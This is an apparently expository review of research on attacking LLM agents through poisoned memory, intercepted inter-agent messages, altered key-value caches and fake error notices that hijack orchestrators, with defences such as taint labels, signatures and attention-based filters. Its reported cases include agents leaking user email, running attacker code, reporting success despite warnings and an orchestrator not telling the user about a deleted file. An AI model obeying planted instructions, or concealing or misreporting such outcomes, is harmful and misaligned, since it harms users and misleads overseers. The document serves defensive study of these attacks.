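An average over tasks also doesn't show how the damage is spread across runs. With A-MEM, the unoptimised poison affected at least one later task in 45.70% of runs. With Letta, it did so in only 16.67% of runs, yet it affected 15.30% of all later tasks. This suggests that the attack on Letta usually failed, but affected most later tasks in the runs where it succeeded.

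### Why memory systems differ

Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time, so most of the difference between them arises at retrieval. A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original text, and it searches those notes directly. Memora extracts short facts but links them to the sessions they came from, so a search that finds a harmless fact can also return the poisoned session.

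Graphiti also keeps the original text, but its search returns only facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the poisoned text word for word, but none of the facts it returned contained the instruction, so checking only the store would have led someone to overestimate the danger.

Mem0 uses a language model to pick out facts before saving anything, and this step dropped the poisoned instruction in about 39% of runs. Letta shows the agent a small core memory in every session, so an instruction saved there can affect later requests that don't resemble it. In longer trajectories that mixed all four domains, the attack's effect on the other systems faded over successive sessions, but it continued to affect about 15% of tasks in Letta.

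The results also varied with the model. GLM-5.3 Flash with Letta retrieved the optimised poison in every later task but acted on it in only 15.09% of them. Graphiti was the least affected system with all four models tested. The ranking of the other systems varied by model, and Memora was the most affected with GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers changed the memory system's model and the agent's model at the same time, so the results do not separate their effects.

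### What optimised poison changed

To make the poisoned text more effective, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite it over several rounds. The model received a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs in a separate simulated environment. The rewritten texts affected a larger share of later tasks in all five systems, with increases of about 2 to 31 percentage points.

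Most of the gain came from making the agent more likely to obey the instructions it retrieved. In Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 64.88% to 72.21%, but the rate at which the agent acted on instructions after retrieving them rose from 23.59% to 64.06%. Mem0 differed in that the new text also survived its extraction step more often, which raised the storage rate from 60.75% to 77.42%.

The optimised poison was sometimes less effective in the session where the agent read it. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in that session in 4.30% of runs, down from 23.12% before optimisation, even though the effect on later tasks increased. A tester who watched only that session would have concluded that the attack had become weaker. The attack could also make the agent worse at the user's own tasks, which might reveal the attack. Success on those tasks fell from 69.46% to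 53.67% with Letta and from 72.25% to 60.74% with A-MEM.

Optimisation also led the agents to write more new copies of the instruction. In A-MEM, the share of poison retrievals that included a copy written after the first session rose from 40% to 63%. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of what it saves, so old records are not copied directly into new ones, but an agent that obeys the instruction leaves a record of doing so. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several such records may make the instruction look like an established requirement. Obedience also produces more copies, so we cannot tell from these numbers alone how much the copies contributed to obedience.

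### Instructions that renew themselves

An attacker can keep an instruction in an agent's memory by making the agent reread it. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose memory is a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text arrives. They injected an instruction to revisit the attacker's page before doing anything else, so the agent kept rereading it. The instruction stayed in memory throughout more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks, while ordinary injections disappeared once the window had filled.

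For agents that search their memory, the researchers used a cruder method. They exposed the agent to poisoned content 300 times, which left about 240 copies of the payload in a database of 3,000 entries. Torres and colleagues object that simple deduplication would defeat this. The criticism is fair for this experiment, although the attack wraps its instruction in varied sentences, so a check for exact duplicates might miss some copies. It does not apply to the sliding-window experiment, which used only three exposures.

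The attack also depended on the agent keeping text verbatim. It succeeded about 77% of the time when memory held the raw history, but at most about 15% of the time when the agent rewrote its experience into lessons.

### Competition from earlier memories

A new agent has little in memory besides the poison. To test an established one, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues filled its memory with about 50 harmless conversations before running the mixed-domain trajectories. The table compares these results with those from the same trajectories run with an empty memory.

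| Memory system | Retrieved, empty start | Retrieved, after history | Tasks affected, empty start | Tasks affected, after history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% |

With the earlier conversations in memory, the systems stored the poison about as often as before but retrieved it much less. Once A-MEM or Memora retrieved it, the agent was about as likely to act on it as it had been without those conversations. The earlier conversations therefore protected these agents by taking up space in the retrieved context that the poison could otherwise have filled.

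Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no affected tasks. The researchers suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory, so it rarely promoted the poison. A separate test is consistent with this explanation. When the optimised poison arrived halfway through a single-domain trajectory rather than at the start, the share of later tasks it affected fell from 46.26% to 6.65% with Letta. With Mem0, it rose slightly, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

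Poison that affects a small share of tasks can still harm many users, and an attacker who wants a single bank transfer needs to affect only one task. With Memora, the poison affected only 5.32% of later tasks after the 50 conversations, but it affected at least one task in 45.16% of runs.

The attack also works less well on tasks outside the attacker's chosen domain. In the mixed-domain runs that started with an empty memory, A-MEM retrieved the poison in 82% of later tasks from that domain and 66% of those from other domains. The agent then acted on it 27% of the time in the chosen domain and 5% elsewhere.

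### Instructions that wait for a sensitive topic

An attacker who wants private information can plant an instruction that stays dormant until the user mentions a sensitive topic. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents. The attacker sends one email to a simulated assistant, which reads it and saves the instruction. When the user later asks for help with a tax return, for example, the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. An attack counts as a success only if that email contains all the personal details in the message.

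The researchers used an automated search to write the attack emails. In each round, a model proposed eight variants, the system tested them on an agent, and the next round built on the better ones. The researchers then tested the best email on new cases, with 100 harmless sessions between the attack and the sensitive topic.

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts the agent maintains | 85% | 15% |
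| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| A long window of recent conversation | 100% | 60% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 85–100%" refers to each model's highest success rate. For GPT-5 mini, the rate ranged from 15% to 85% depending on the type of memory. Results also varied widely when Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions and ran the test 20 times, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for search over past conversations and 33 for the long window.

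The attack did not fade steadily over the 100 sessions, whereas 50 earlier conversations roughly halved the effect in most of MemoryDojo's systems. The two results are compatible because Das and colleagues measured a single session in which the user raised the topic meant to trigger the payload. A search for memories about tax is likely to find an instruction about tax, even if the store contains many conversations about other things.

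### Storing an instruction and acting on it

A test that finds no harmful action can be misleading. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, measuring separately whether the agent saved a malicious instruction and whether it acted on it. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. One document was a fake rule requiring the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to draft a project update.

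The agent had only three documents to search and two were malicious, so exposure was almost certain. The results therefore show how models respond to such an instruction, but not how often they would come across one.

Seven models leaked the email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven others did so less often. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 leaked the email in one of ten runs, and GPT-5.1 leaked it in all ten. Models also differed in whether and how they saved the attacker's address. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save it, and when Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did, they included it in a security warning. GPT-5.6 Luna used its save tool in every run but never stored the address, so counting calls to the tool would have overstated the attack's success.

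GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the address but leaked nothing in 40 runs each. They had sent almost no email, because the user had asked only for a draft and had not supplied any project news. When Leong supplied the news and asked them to send the message, GPT-5.4 leaked it in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6. The models had leaked nothing earlier because of how the task was set up, not because they resisted the instruction.

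The models' saved memories help explain the difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, 11 of the 17 runs that stored a plain forwarding rule ended in a leak. None of the other 23 runs did, whether the memory held a warning, a note to verify the rule first or no mention of the address. This is a correlation in a small follow-up test, but it suggests that a model can protect itself by saving a warning or a note to verify alongside an instruction.

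### Filtering what enters memory

Most defences act either when the system writes a memory or when the agent uses one. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, acts at both points. Before the system saves a memory, a language model scores it on questions such as whether it could change the agent's behaviour, comes from a trusted source and contradicts other memories. Fixed rules turn the scores into a decision, and a second model checks whether the text has manipulated the first. Another screen checks memories when the agent retrieves them.

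The strictest version of the defence let in an average of 15% of malicious memories with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen reduced overall attack success to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. Usefulness hardly changed in a simulated week of office work. Torres and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

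Das and colleagues let their attackers adapt to each defence. They also measured performance on seven kinds of ordinary task separately, because an average can hide complete failure on one of them. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory system that searches past conversations.

| Defence | Average task success | Attack success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 85% | n/a |
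| Save only the user's own messages | 89% | 5% | The assistant forgets most of its own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 71% | 5% | It cannot recall anything from those sessions |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 89% | 30% | Longer memories may lose their meaning |
| Block sending after untrusted input | 71% | 0% | It cannot read an email and then reply without the user's help |

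Which defence least reduces an assistant's usefulness depends on what the assistant is used for. If it saves nothing from the inbox, someone who uses it mainly to remember personal preferences might barely notice, but someone who wants it to keep track of agreements made by email would have no reason to give it a memory.

A user could also approve each new memory before the system saves it. Das, Leong and Torres did not test this, so it is unclear how well it would work or how much of the user's attention it would take. It would expose obvious commands, but a user can't easily check a plausible claim about a supplier's new address. An attacker can also exploit a routine "yes", as shown by the conditional commands that OpenClaw stored in 67.89% of trials.

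### Limiting what a memory can authorise

The last defence in the table accepts that malicious text may reach memory and limits what the agent can do after retrieving it. The system labels each session as tainted once the agent reads the inbox, and it gives the same label to everything saved afterwards. Retrieving a tainted memory taints the new session, and the system blocks sending in any tainted session:

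$$\text{reads inbox}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{tainted memory}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{tainted later session}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{sending blocked}$$

Das and colleagues use this chain to prove that the attack cannot succeed. To influence the later session, the payload has to enter the agent's context, but this disables the tools the payload needs. The attack's wording makes no difference because no model has to evaluate it. The proof assumes that the labels follow the information everywhere, so it does not cover the laundering described earlier.

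Labels also have to record whose preference a memory describes. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that read other agents' posts on a social platform. The attacking agent's post quotes a conversation in which its own user says they prefer a certain tool. The post correctly identifies its author, but the victim's memory system saves the preference as belonging to the victim's user. Across five memory systems and six models, this steered the victim to the attacker's tool 92.37% of the time on average. A label showing which site the post came from would be accurate but would not correct the mistake. A rule that restricts everything learned from outside could still help if it also covers information the agent passes to tools.

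Leong tested a simpler restriction in which agents could save memories but had no tool for reading their contents. This stopped the attack on eight of the nine open-weight models tested, all chosen because they reliably stored the malicious rule. Leong did not measure how much the restriction harms performance on tasks that need those memories. In further tests, some models got around the restriction by finding the original document again. Mistral Large 3 did this and leaked the email in 39 of 40 runs.

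A more selective version left the tool in place but removed unapproved email addresses and forwarding instructions from its output. This cut attack success from 100% to zero on three models while leaving the rest of the memory available. The filter relies on recognising patterns in text, so Leong expects that an attacker could evade it by encoding the address. It also leaves the original document unchanged.

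Telling the model not to obey its memories gave inconsistent results across models. Leong added a rule to the agent's standing instructions that memory was untrusted and that only the user could choose recipients. GPT-5.1 followed this rule in all 50 runs, and GPT-4.1 mini ignored it in all 50.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The success rates above come from simulated inboxes, bank accounts and other tools, but researchers have also attacked deployed products. Das and colleagues cite demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini in which a planted memory could expose a user's data, and say most such cases were proofs of concept that vendors then patched. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated on Amazon Bedrock that an indirect injection could cause lasting malicious behaviour through an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*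 lists this work among real-world incidents, although it shows what an attacker could do and does not document an attack on a customer.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described real-world manipulation of AI memory for profit, which they called AI Recommendation Poisoning. In MemoryDojo's travel tasks, the attacker similarly wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel. This manipulation may be harder to notice than a stolen invoice, because the recommendation looks ordinary and the user has no reason to suspect that a third party chose it.

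## Intercepting and rewriting messages between agents

An attacker who can change the messages an agent receives doesn't need to touch its model or its memory. In the invoice example, the research agent could recommend a safe library, and the attacker could change the message to recommend a malicious one before it reaches the coding agent. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an agent-in-the-middle attack. The attacker uses their own language model to read the intercepted messages and write new instructions for the victim agent.

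### What the attacker can reach

The attacker intercepts and alters only the messages sent to one agent, the victim. They know the system's task, but not how its agents are connected or which models those agents use. They cannot alter any agent, including the victim, or any tool or database. They can influence the system only through what the victim writes after reading the altered messages.

Whether an attacker could intercept messages depends on where the agents run. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, point out that popular frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly pass messages inside a program or between programs on one machine. Anyone able to change those messages probably controls the machine already. When developers spread agents over several servers, the messages cross a network, and interception becomes more plausible. The attack by He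 and colleagues was meant for such decentralised systems, although they simulated the interception.

### The attack on a chain of three agents

Take a chain $A_1\rightarrow A_2\rightarrow A_3$ with $A_2$ as the victim. In the paper's notation, $\mathcal{A}_2^r=\{A_1\}$ is the set of agents that send messages to $A_2$, and $\mathcal{A}_2^s=\{A_3\}$ is the set that receives messages from it. The user's question goes to $A_1$, which writes an analysis and sends it on. The attacker's agent $A^{ad}$ intercepts the analysis and produces an instruction:

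$$I^t=A^{ad}\bigl(I^{t-1},\ M^t_{vic,r},\ G\bigr)$$

$M^t_{vic,r}$ is the set of messages intercepted on their way to the victim in exchange $t$, here just the analysis from $A_1$. $G$ is the attacker's goal and $I^{t-1}$ is the previous instruction, if there was one. The victim, $A_2$, reads $I^t$ and replies to $A_3$, which submits the final answer. If the goal is to stop the system from working, $A_1$ might explain a biology question correctly, but $I^t$ might warn $A_2$ that the question is risky, so $A_3$ would receive a refusal.

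In a debate, the other agents' replies come back to the victim. The attacker's model can read them, judge how well its last instruction worked and write a better one. It gets no such feedback in a one-way chain, so this revision step probably contributes little to the high success rates on chains.

### Which attacks worked

He and colleagues built systems in the AutoGen and Camel frameworks, using GPT-4o for every agent and for the attacker. They tested four topologies: a chain of three agents, a tree with two parents and four children, a complete graph of three agents, and a group of four with random connections. The tasks were multiple-choice biology and physics questions from MMLU and short programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP.

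The attacker had two kinds of goal. The first was a specific change to the output. On questions, the attacker wanted the system to move its answer four letters along the alphabet, the same shift that MINJA used. On programming problems, the attacker wanted it to add a function that lists the files in the user's directory. The second goal was denial of service, in which the system refuses the task.

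| Framework and goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, changed biology answer | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| AutoGen, function added to HumanEval code | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| AutoGen, refusal on biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Camel, changed biology answer | 81.7% | 48.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Camel, function added to HumanEval code | 97.6% | 94.7% | 96.2% | 76.5% |
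| Camel, refusal on biology | 98.4% | 93.3% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

Later tables in the paper swap Camel's tree and complete-graph figures for changed answers, so the order of those two is uncertain.

Adding code was easier than changing an answer, probably because the extra function left the requested program intact and gave the other agents nothing to disagree with. A changed answer contradicts their own work. This change was also conspicuous, as in MINJA, so the biology figures show that agents will pass on a strange label but don't measure how often an attacker could persuade a group to accept a plausible wrong answer.

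The paper describes denial of service as consistently more successful than the specific changes. This is true for the questions, but on the programming problems, the added function succeeded more often than the refusal in 15 of 16 comparisons.

He and colleagues conclude that chains are the most vulnerable topology, but the victim's position mattered about as much. With AutoGen on biology questions, moving the attack from a child to a parent in the tree raised its success rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the complete graph, moving it from the second speaker to the third raised the rate from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly higher than in the chain. When an attack targets the last agent to speak, the others have little chance to object.

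A later replication also casts doubt on the ranking. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description and ran it on Gemma 4. On science and maths questions, the chain was the safest topology under AutoGen, with an attack success rate of 20.1% against 83.7% for the complete graph. Under Camel, the chain was the most vulnerable, at 89.8% against 1.4% for the tree. On programming problems, the attack succeeded every time under AutoGen, whatever the topology. The framework seems to affect the outcome as much as the topology does, or more, at least when the agents themselves are honest.

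### MetaGPT and ChatDev

He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate a software company. One of them, MetaGPT, passes work from product manager to architect, project manager and engineer. The added function reached the finished code in 75.7% to 100% of tasks, whichever of the four received the altered messages. Lun and colleagues later attacked MetaGPT running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and succeeded on 90% of HumanEval tasks and 100% of MBPP tasks, so the weakness was not limited to GPT-4o.

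ChatDev resisted these attacks better. Altering messages to its chief executive or chief product officer never worked, but altering messages to its chief technology officer worked 45.4% to 55.9% of the time, and to its programmer 60.1% to 69.3%. ChatDev fixes the goal and permitted output of each phase, and the chief executive and chief product officer take no part in writing code, so they cannot pass along a malicious function. He et al. note that such strict formats would not suit an open debate.

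The tests on MetaGPT and ChatDev were benchmark runs of publicly available frameworks, although the paper calls both real-world applications. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, cautions that a vulnerability found in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems.

Yan and colleagues trained a model to spread its tampering over several rounds of conversation. The model reached its goal 71.8% to 95.3% of the time across six kinds of task and three topologies. Because it chose its own goal for each task, these success rates are not directly comparable with those for a fixed goal.

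### Agents that exchange internal states

Agents in some newer systems communicate without text. When a model reads a passage, it computes a large set of numbers for each token and stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the passage again. One agent can send this cache to another, which saves time but leaves no message for a person or a filter to read.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, tested whether an attacker could corrupt such a handoff without any malicious text. They ran each problem twice, once normally and once with a text attack, and kept the cases where only the attacked run failed. For each of these they took the difference between the two sets of internal states, $\delta_i=z_i^{-}-z_i^{+}$, where the minus sign marks the attacked run. From these differences they estimated a common direction $d$. They then ran the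 system without the text attack and shifted its internal states along that direction, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha d$$

The system had four agents built on Qwen3 4B and solved 87.0% of school maths problems without interference. With one simple estimate of $d$, shifting the cache between two agents cut accuracy to between 43.4% and 49.6%. Shifting an agent's own hidden states did less damage, leaving accuracy between 69.3% and 87.3%. A direction trained to produce wrong answers was far more damaging, cutting accuracy to as low as 2.7%. On programming tasks, however, the trained direction did more damage inside the planner and the refiner than in the caches they passed on.

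Random shifts of the same strength at the same point did much less harm, leaving accuracy at 87.9% on average, compared with 43.4% for the estimated direction. The harm therefore depended on the direction of the shift. However, Wang and colleagues report the strongest setting they found in each case. Median accuracy was 81.0% across all the valid settings they tried for this kind of cache attack.

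The attacker also needs far more access than someone who intercepts text, because they must record and change a running model's internal states. This might be possible for someone who has broken into the servers or who supplies the caching software. The attack may be detectable, too. A monitor based only on normal runs caught 84.9% of the weakest cache shifts, with false alarms on 4.4% of normal runs. Those weak shifts did little damage, and the monitor caught every shift at four times that strength. It was much worse at detecting changes to an agent's own hidden states.

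A cache can carry injected instructions past a model's defenses even when nobody tampers with the cache. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs between different models, which need a mapper to convert one model's cache into a form the other can use. A model trained to resist prompt injection followed only 0.4% of injected instructions when it read the text itself. When a smaller model read the text and passed on its cache, the resistant model followed about 30% through the standard mappers and up to 44.2% through another. It had been trained to distrust outside text, but in the handoff it never read that text. The attacker only needs to put instructions on a web page that the smaller agent will open.

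### What encryption and signatures can prevent

Ordinary network security has long had answers to interception. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing a message, and a digital signature reveals any change. The sender signs message $m$ with a private key $sk$, and the receiver checks what arrived, $m'$, with the matching public key $pk$:

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(m',\sigma)=1\ \text{ only if }\ m'=m$$

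*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication. Agent2Agent, a protocol for connecting agents from different makers, lets agents sign the cards that describe them but defines no integrity check for the messages they send.

Encryption alone does not fully protect messages between agents, because it covers one connection at a time. Lun and colleagues point out that agents often communicate through a gateway or message broker that decrypts the traffic. Whoever controls it can rewrite a message and encrypt it again. If the original sender signs the message, the recipient can detect the change.

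*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much signatures help. In the system it tested, an orchestrator reads a business request and lists its mandatory requirements. Two other agents propose settings, and a fourth makes the final decision. Ordinary software signs the list and checks the decision against it. The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke a user requirement. The GPT-5.6 Luna figures come from only 12 tasks.

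| Model | Altered in transit, unsigned | Altered in transit, signed | Signed, no attack | Signed, corrupted before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 0% | 8.3% | 75.0% |

Signing stopped every alteration in transit, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do, but the system did not complete those tasks. With Qwen3, it rejected the altered list and refused to act in 97.9% of runs, and failed for other reasons in the rest. An attacker could therefore still cause a denial of service by altering messages.

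MIRROR deals with this by sending each message over several routes and accepting the version that more than half of them deliver. With five routes, the original message still got through when an attacker controlled two, but an attacker who controlled three always succeeded. The method doesn't require anyone to manage keys, but the routes have to be independent, and in the experiments all five shared one underlying service. Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever an organisation can already manage keys.

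The last column of the table shows the limit of both methods. Chen, Zhu and colleagues added one malicious line to the text that the orchestrator read before it wrote the list. The orchestrator left out or changed a requirement, and the software signed the result. Whenever a requirement in that column was broken, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. Checks before signing blocked all of these attacks but also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. These results are a best case, since the researchers had based the checks' word lists on the wording of the attacks.

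The same limit applies to an agent with a backdoor or a poisoned memory, because its signature is still valid. If the research agent in the invoice example relies on a false web page, it will sign the false recommendation. *PCM* (2026) proposes that messages carry log records to back up their claims, so an agent asking for a $120 refund, for example, would have to attach evidence. This should work for claims about things the system has recorded, but a judgement that a software library is safe would be harder to support.

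### Scoring messages by a model's attention

If a valid signature can accompany a false message, something also has to judge the content. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, do this by looking inside a model as it reads. A language model assigns attention weights to the tokens in its input, which set how much it draws on each one. Every layer does this several times in parallel, and each of these parallel parts is called a head. For a message $M$ of $|M|$ tokens, the method computes the geometric mean of the weights in layer $l$ and head $h$:

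$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(M)=\prod_{i=1}^{|M|}\bigl(\alpha_i^{l,h}\bigr)^{1/|M|}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that the last token of the input gives to token $i$ of the message. Averaging over the layers leaves one number per head, or 32 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. Six small classifiers turn these numbers into separate probabilities that the message is factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system blocks a message if any of the six probabilities is too high.

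He, Dai and colleagues tested this filter on four sets of tasks and three topologies. It caught 79.5% to 87.1% of the messages in agent-in-the-middle attacks and wrongly flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of normal ones. A language model asked to rate the messages caught only 52.9% to 67.7% and took 11.71 seconds per message, compared with 0.41 for the filter. On physics questions in a complete graph, the filter cut the success rate of denial-of-service attacks from 94.6% to 23.5%. It also worked when the agents used GPT-4o and a separate Llama model read their messages.

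The success rates for other attacks make the filter look less effective than it was, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. In the same physics test, one attack that inserts errors into an agent's messages succeeded 74.5% of the time without the filter and 49.1% with it. But the filtered system got 42.6% of questions wrong with no attack, so the filter had removed most of the attack's effect. The paper reports that the filter reduces accuracy by less than 2%, but its own figures show errors on one set of programming tasks rising from 28.7% to 32.8%.

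The system can also remove an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries look untrustworthy. This rule identified the attacked agent every time, never removed one in normal runs, and cut the success rate of agent-in-the-middle attacks to 2.5% or less. In those attacks, though, the removed agent is honest and someone else is altering its incoming messages. Removing it deprives the system of a working member, and the attacker still has access to the network.

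He, Dai and colleagues discuss, but did not test, attackers who know about the filter. They argue that such an attacker would need to see the trust scores to refine a message against them. That may be too optimistic, because the filter could catch a clear, relevant and well-written message with one false fact only by checking its accuracy, where the method is weakest. At the setting that best separated true messages from false ones, the accuracy classifier flagged 33% of acceptable messages. The researchers therefore send uncertain cases to a model with web search, which could check a claim about a public software library but not that a supplier has changed its bank account.

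## Redirecting the agent that assigns the work

An attacker who cannot intercept messages between agents can still influence what the agents write in them. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, put hostile text in web pages and files that an agent read and reported on. The report led the system to hand work to an agent with more powerful tools. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next and what that agent does.

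### How a false error becomes a task

In the invoice example, suppose the research agent opens a page about a PDF library. The attacker has put a false error notice on it claiming that the documentation will open only after the visitor runs a small program. The research agent cannot run programs, so it reports the problem to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's job includes finding ways around obstacles, so it assigns the task to its coding agent, which can run programs. The coding agent runs the attacker's program with the user's permissions. The reviewer later checks the invoice script and finds nothing wrong.

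Triedman and colleagues write such a run as a chain of actions:

$$A_1^{\alpha}\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow A_i^{\sigma(d')}\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{Out}(A_i^{\sigma(d')})\ }\text{the attacker's chosen actions}$$

Here $A_1^{\alpha}$ means agent $A_1$ takes action $\alpha$, and $A_i^{\sigma(d')}$ means agent $A_i$ reads the hostile document $d'$. $\mathrm{Out}$ is the report $A_i$ produces. The attacker controls only $d'$, but the next step depends on the report about it.

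### Why each agent can do its job and the system still fail

Agents exchange both data, the content someone asked for, such as the text of a page, and metadata, which the system uses to coordinate its work, such as error messages and progress updates. In the systems Triedman and colleagues tested, both travel in the same text, so a real browser error and a sentence on a web page that imitates one can look the same to the orchestrator.

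The orchestrator also becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its authority to assign work to the coding agent on behalf of the page's author, who has no such authority. *SoK* traces such failures to the loss of a request's origin, purpose or scope as agents pass it on. Checking each step separately would not help much, because the research agent is allowed to read pages and report errors, the orchestrator to assign tasks, and the coding agent to run programs. Someone can see the violation only by following the request back to the web page.

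Telling the orchestrator to ignore errors would block this attack, but it would also make the system much less useful. Users want agents that can handle genuine problems, such as pages that fail to load or libraries that need installing.

### Results on the frameworks of 2025

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with four models. In the main experiment, a web page led the system to download a file and run the program inside it, which would have given the attacker remote access to the machine. The last column shows how well three older prompt injection templates with the same aim worked.

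| Framework and coordination method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, fixed order of agents | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

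The paper gives these results as 45% to 64%, averaged over the models, but the rows average about 49% to 77%. The paper appears to have swapped AutoGen's web-page and local-file averages, which would account for most of the difference.

The experiment shows that a fake status report works where a blunt order fails, at least in a comparison with three handwritten templates of older injections. It does not show that injection in general is harmless to these systems, because a false error is also an indirect prompt injection in the usual sense.

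The attack was less reliable when one page held both the false error and the program, succeeding in 0% to 37% of runs under AutoGen, depending on the model and coordination method. Stealing personal data through Crew AI took more steps and worked in 3% to 65% of runs. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in a separate system of six agents, injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time and those that manipulated the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time.

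### When an agent refuses or raises a warning

GPT-4o never ran the remote-access program when a user asked for it directly, and it refused outright in 72% of those tests. Yet systems built on it ran the program in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. The model had learned to refuse obviously harmful requests, but in the web attacks the request looked like a step in an ordinary task.

Even a refusal did not always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-executing agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent noted in its code that the program was dangerous but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to go ahead. Triedman and colleagues give these as examples and do not report how often they occurred.

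Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, examined the same gap between direct and relayed requests by testing whether 18 models would install malware when the command came from a user, a poisoned document or another agent. Seventeen models installed it at least once when the command came from a user, and fifteen when it came from a document. All 18 did so at least once when another agent passed on the command, including the three that had never followed the document's instructions.

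The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once in up to 18 runs. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, so its compliance may reflect that narrow role as much as any special trust in other agents.

A second agent assigned to check the first one's work can make the same mistake. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a MiniMax-M3 orchestrator asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to delete a file. One agent read the page and deleted the file. Another visited the page to verify the summary and also followed the instruction. The orchestrator kept relying on both agents and never told the user about the missing file.

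### Newer models and weaker readers

Models have become better at recognising crude injections, but delegation can undo some of that progress. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested Claude Code, with Opus 5 as the orchestrator, and Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both resisted explicit instructions wherever the researchers tried them. Forged records, which contained no instructions, were more successful.

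The researchers asked 180 questions about fictional events and hid forged files among genuine ones. Most forgeries contained two clues: they were dated earlier than the records they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a registration line. The table shows for how many of the 180 questions the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker agent works alone | Orchestrator relies on the weaker agent | Orchestrator relies on an equally strong agent |
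|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged files | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | Not tested | 180 | Not tested |

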